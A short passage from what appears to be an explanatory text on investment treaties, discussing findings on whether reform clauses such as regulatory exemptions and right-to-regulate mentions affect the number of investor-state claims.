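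The same work found no consistent benefit from the clauses that reformers recommend. Treaties that exempt regulation from their expropriation clauses had fewer claims, but those that mention a right to regulate had more. The mention probably did not cause the extra claims, since states may add it because they already expect claims or because their treaty partners have many active investors. Counting claims also misses some of the benefit, because a clause could help State C win a case even if it did not stop the owner from filing one.
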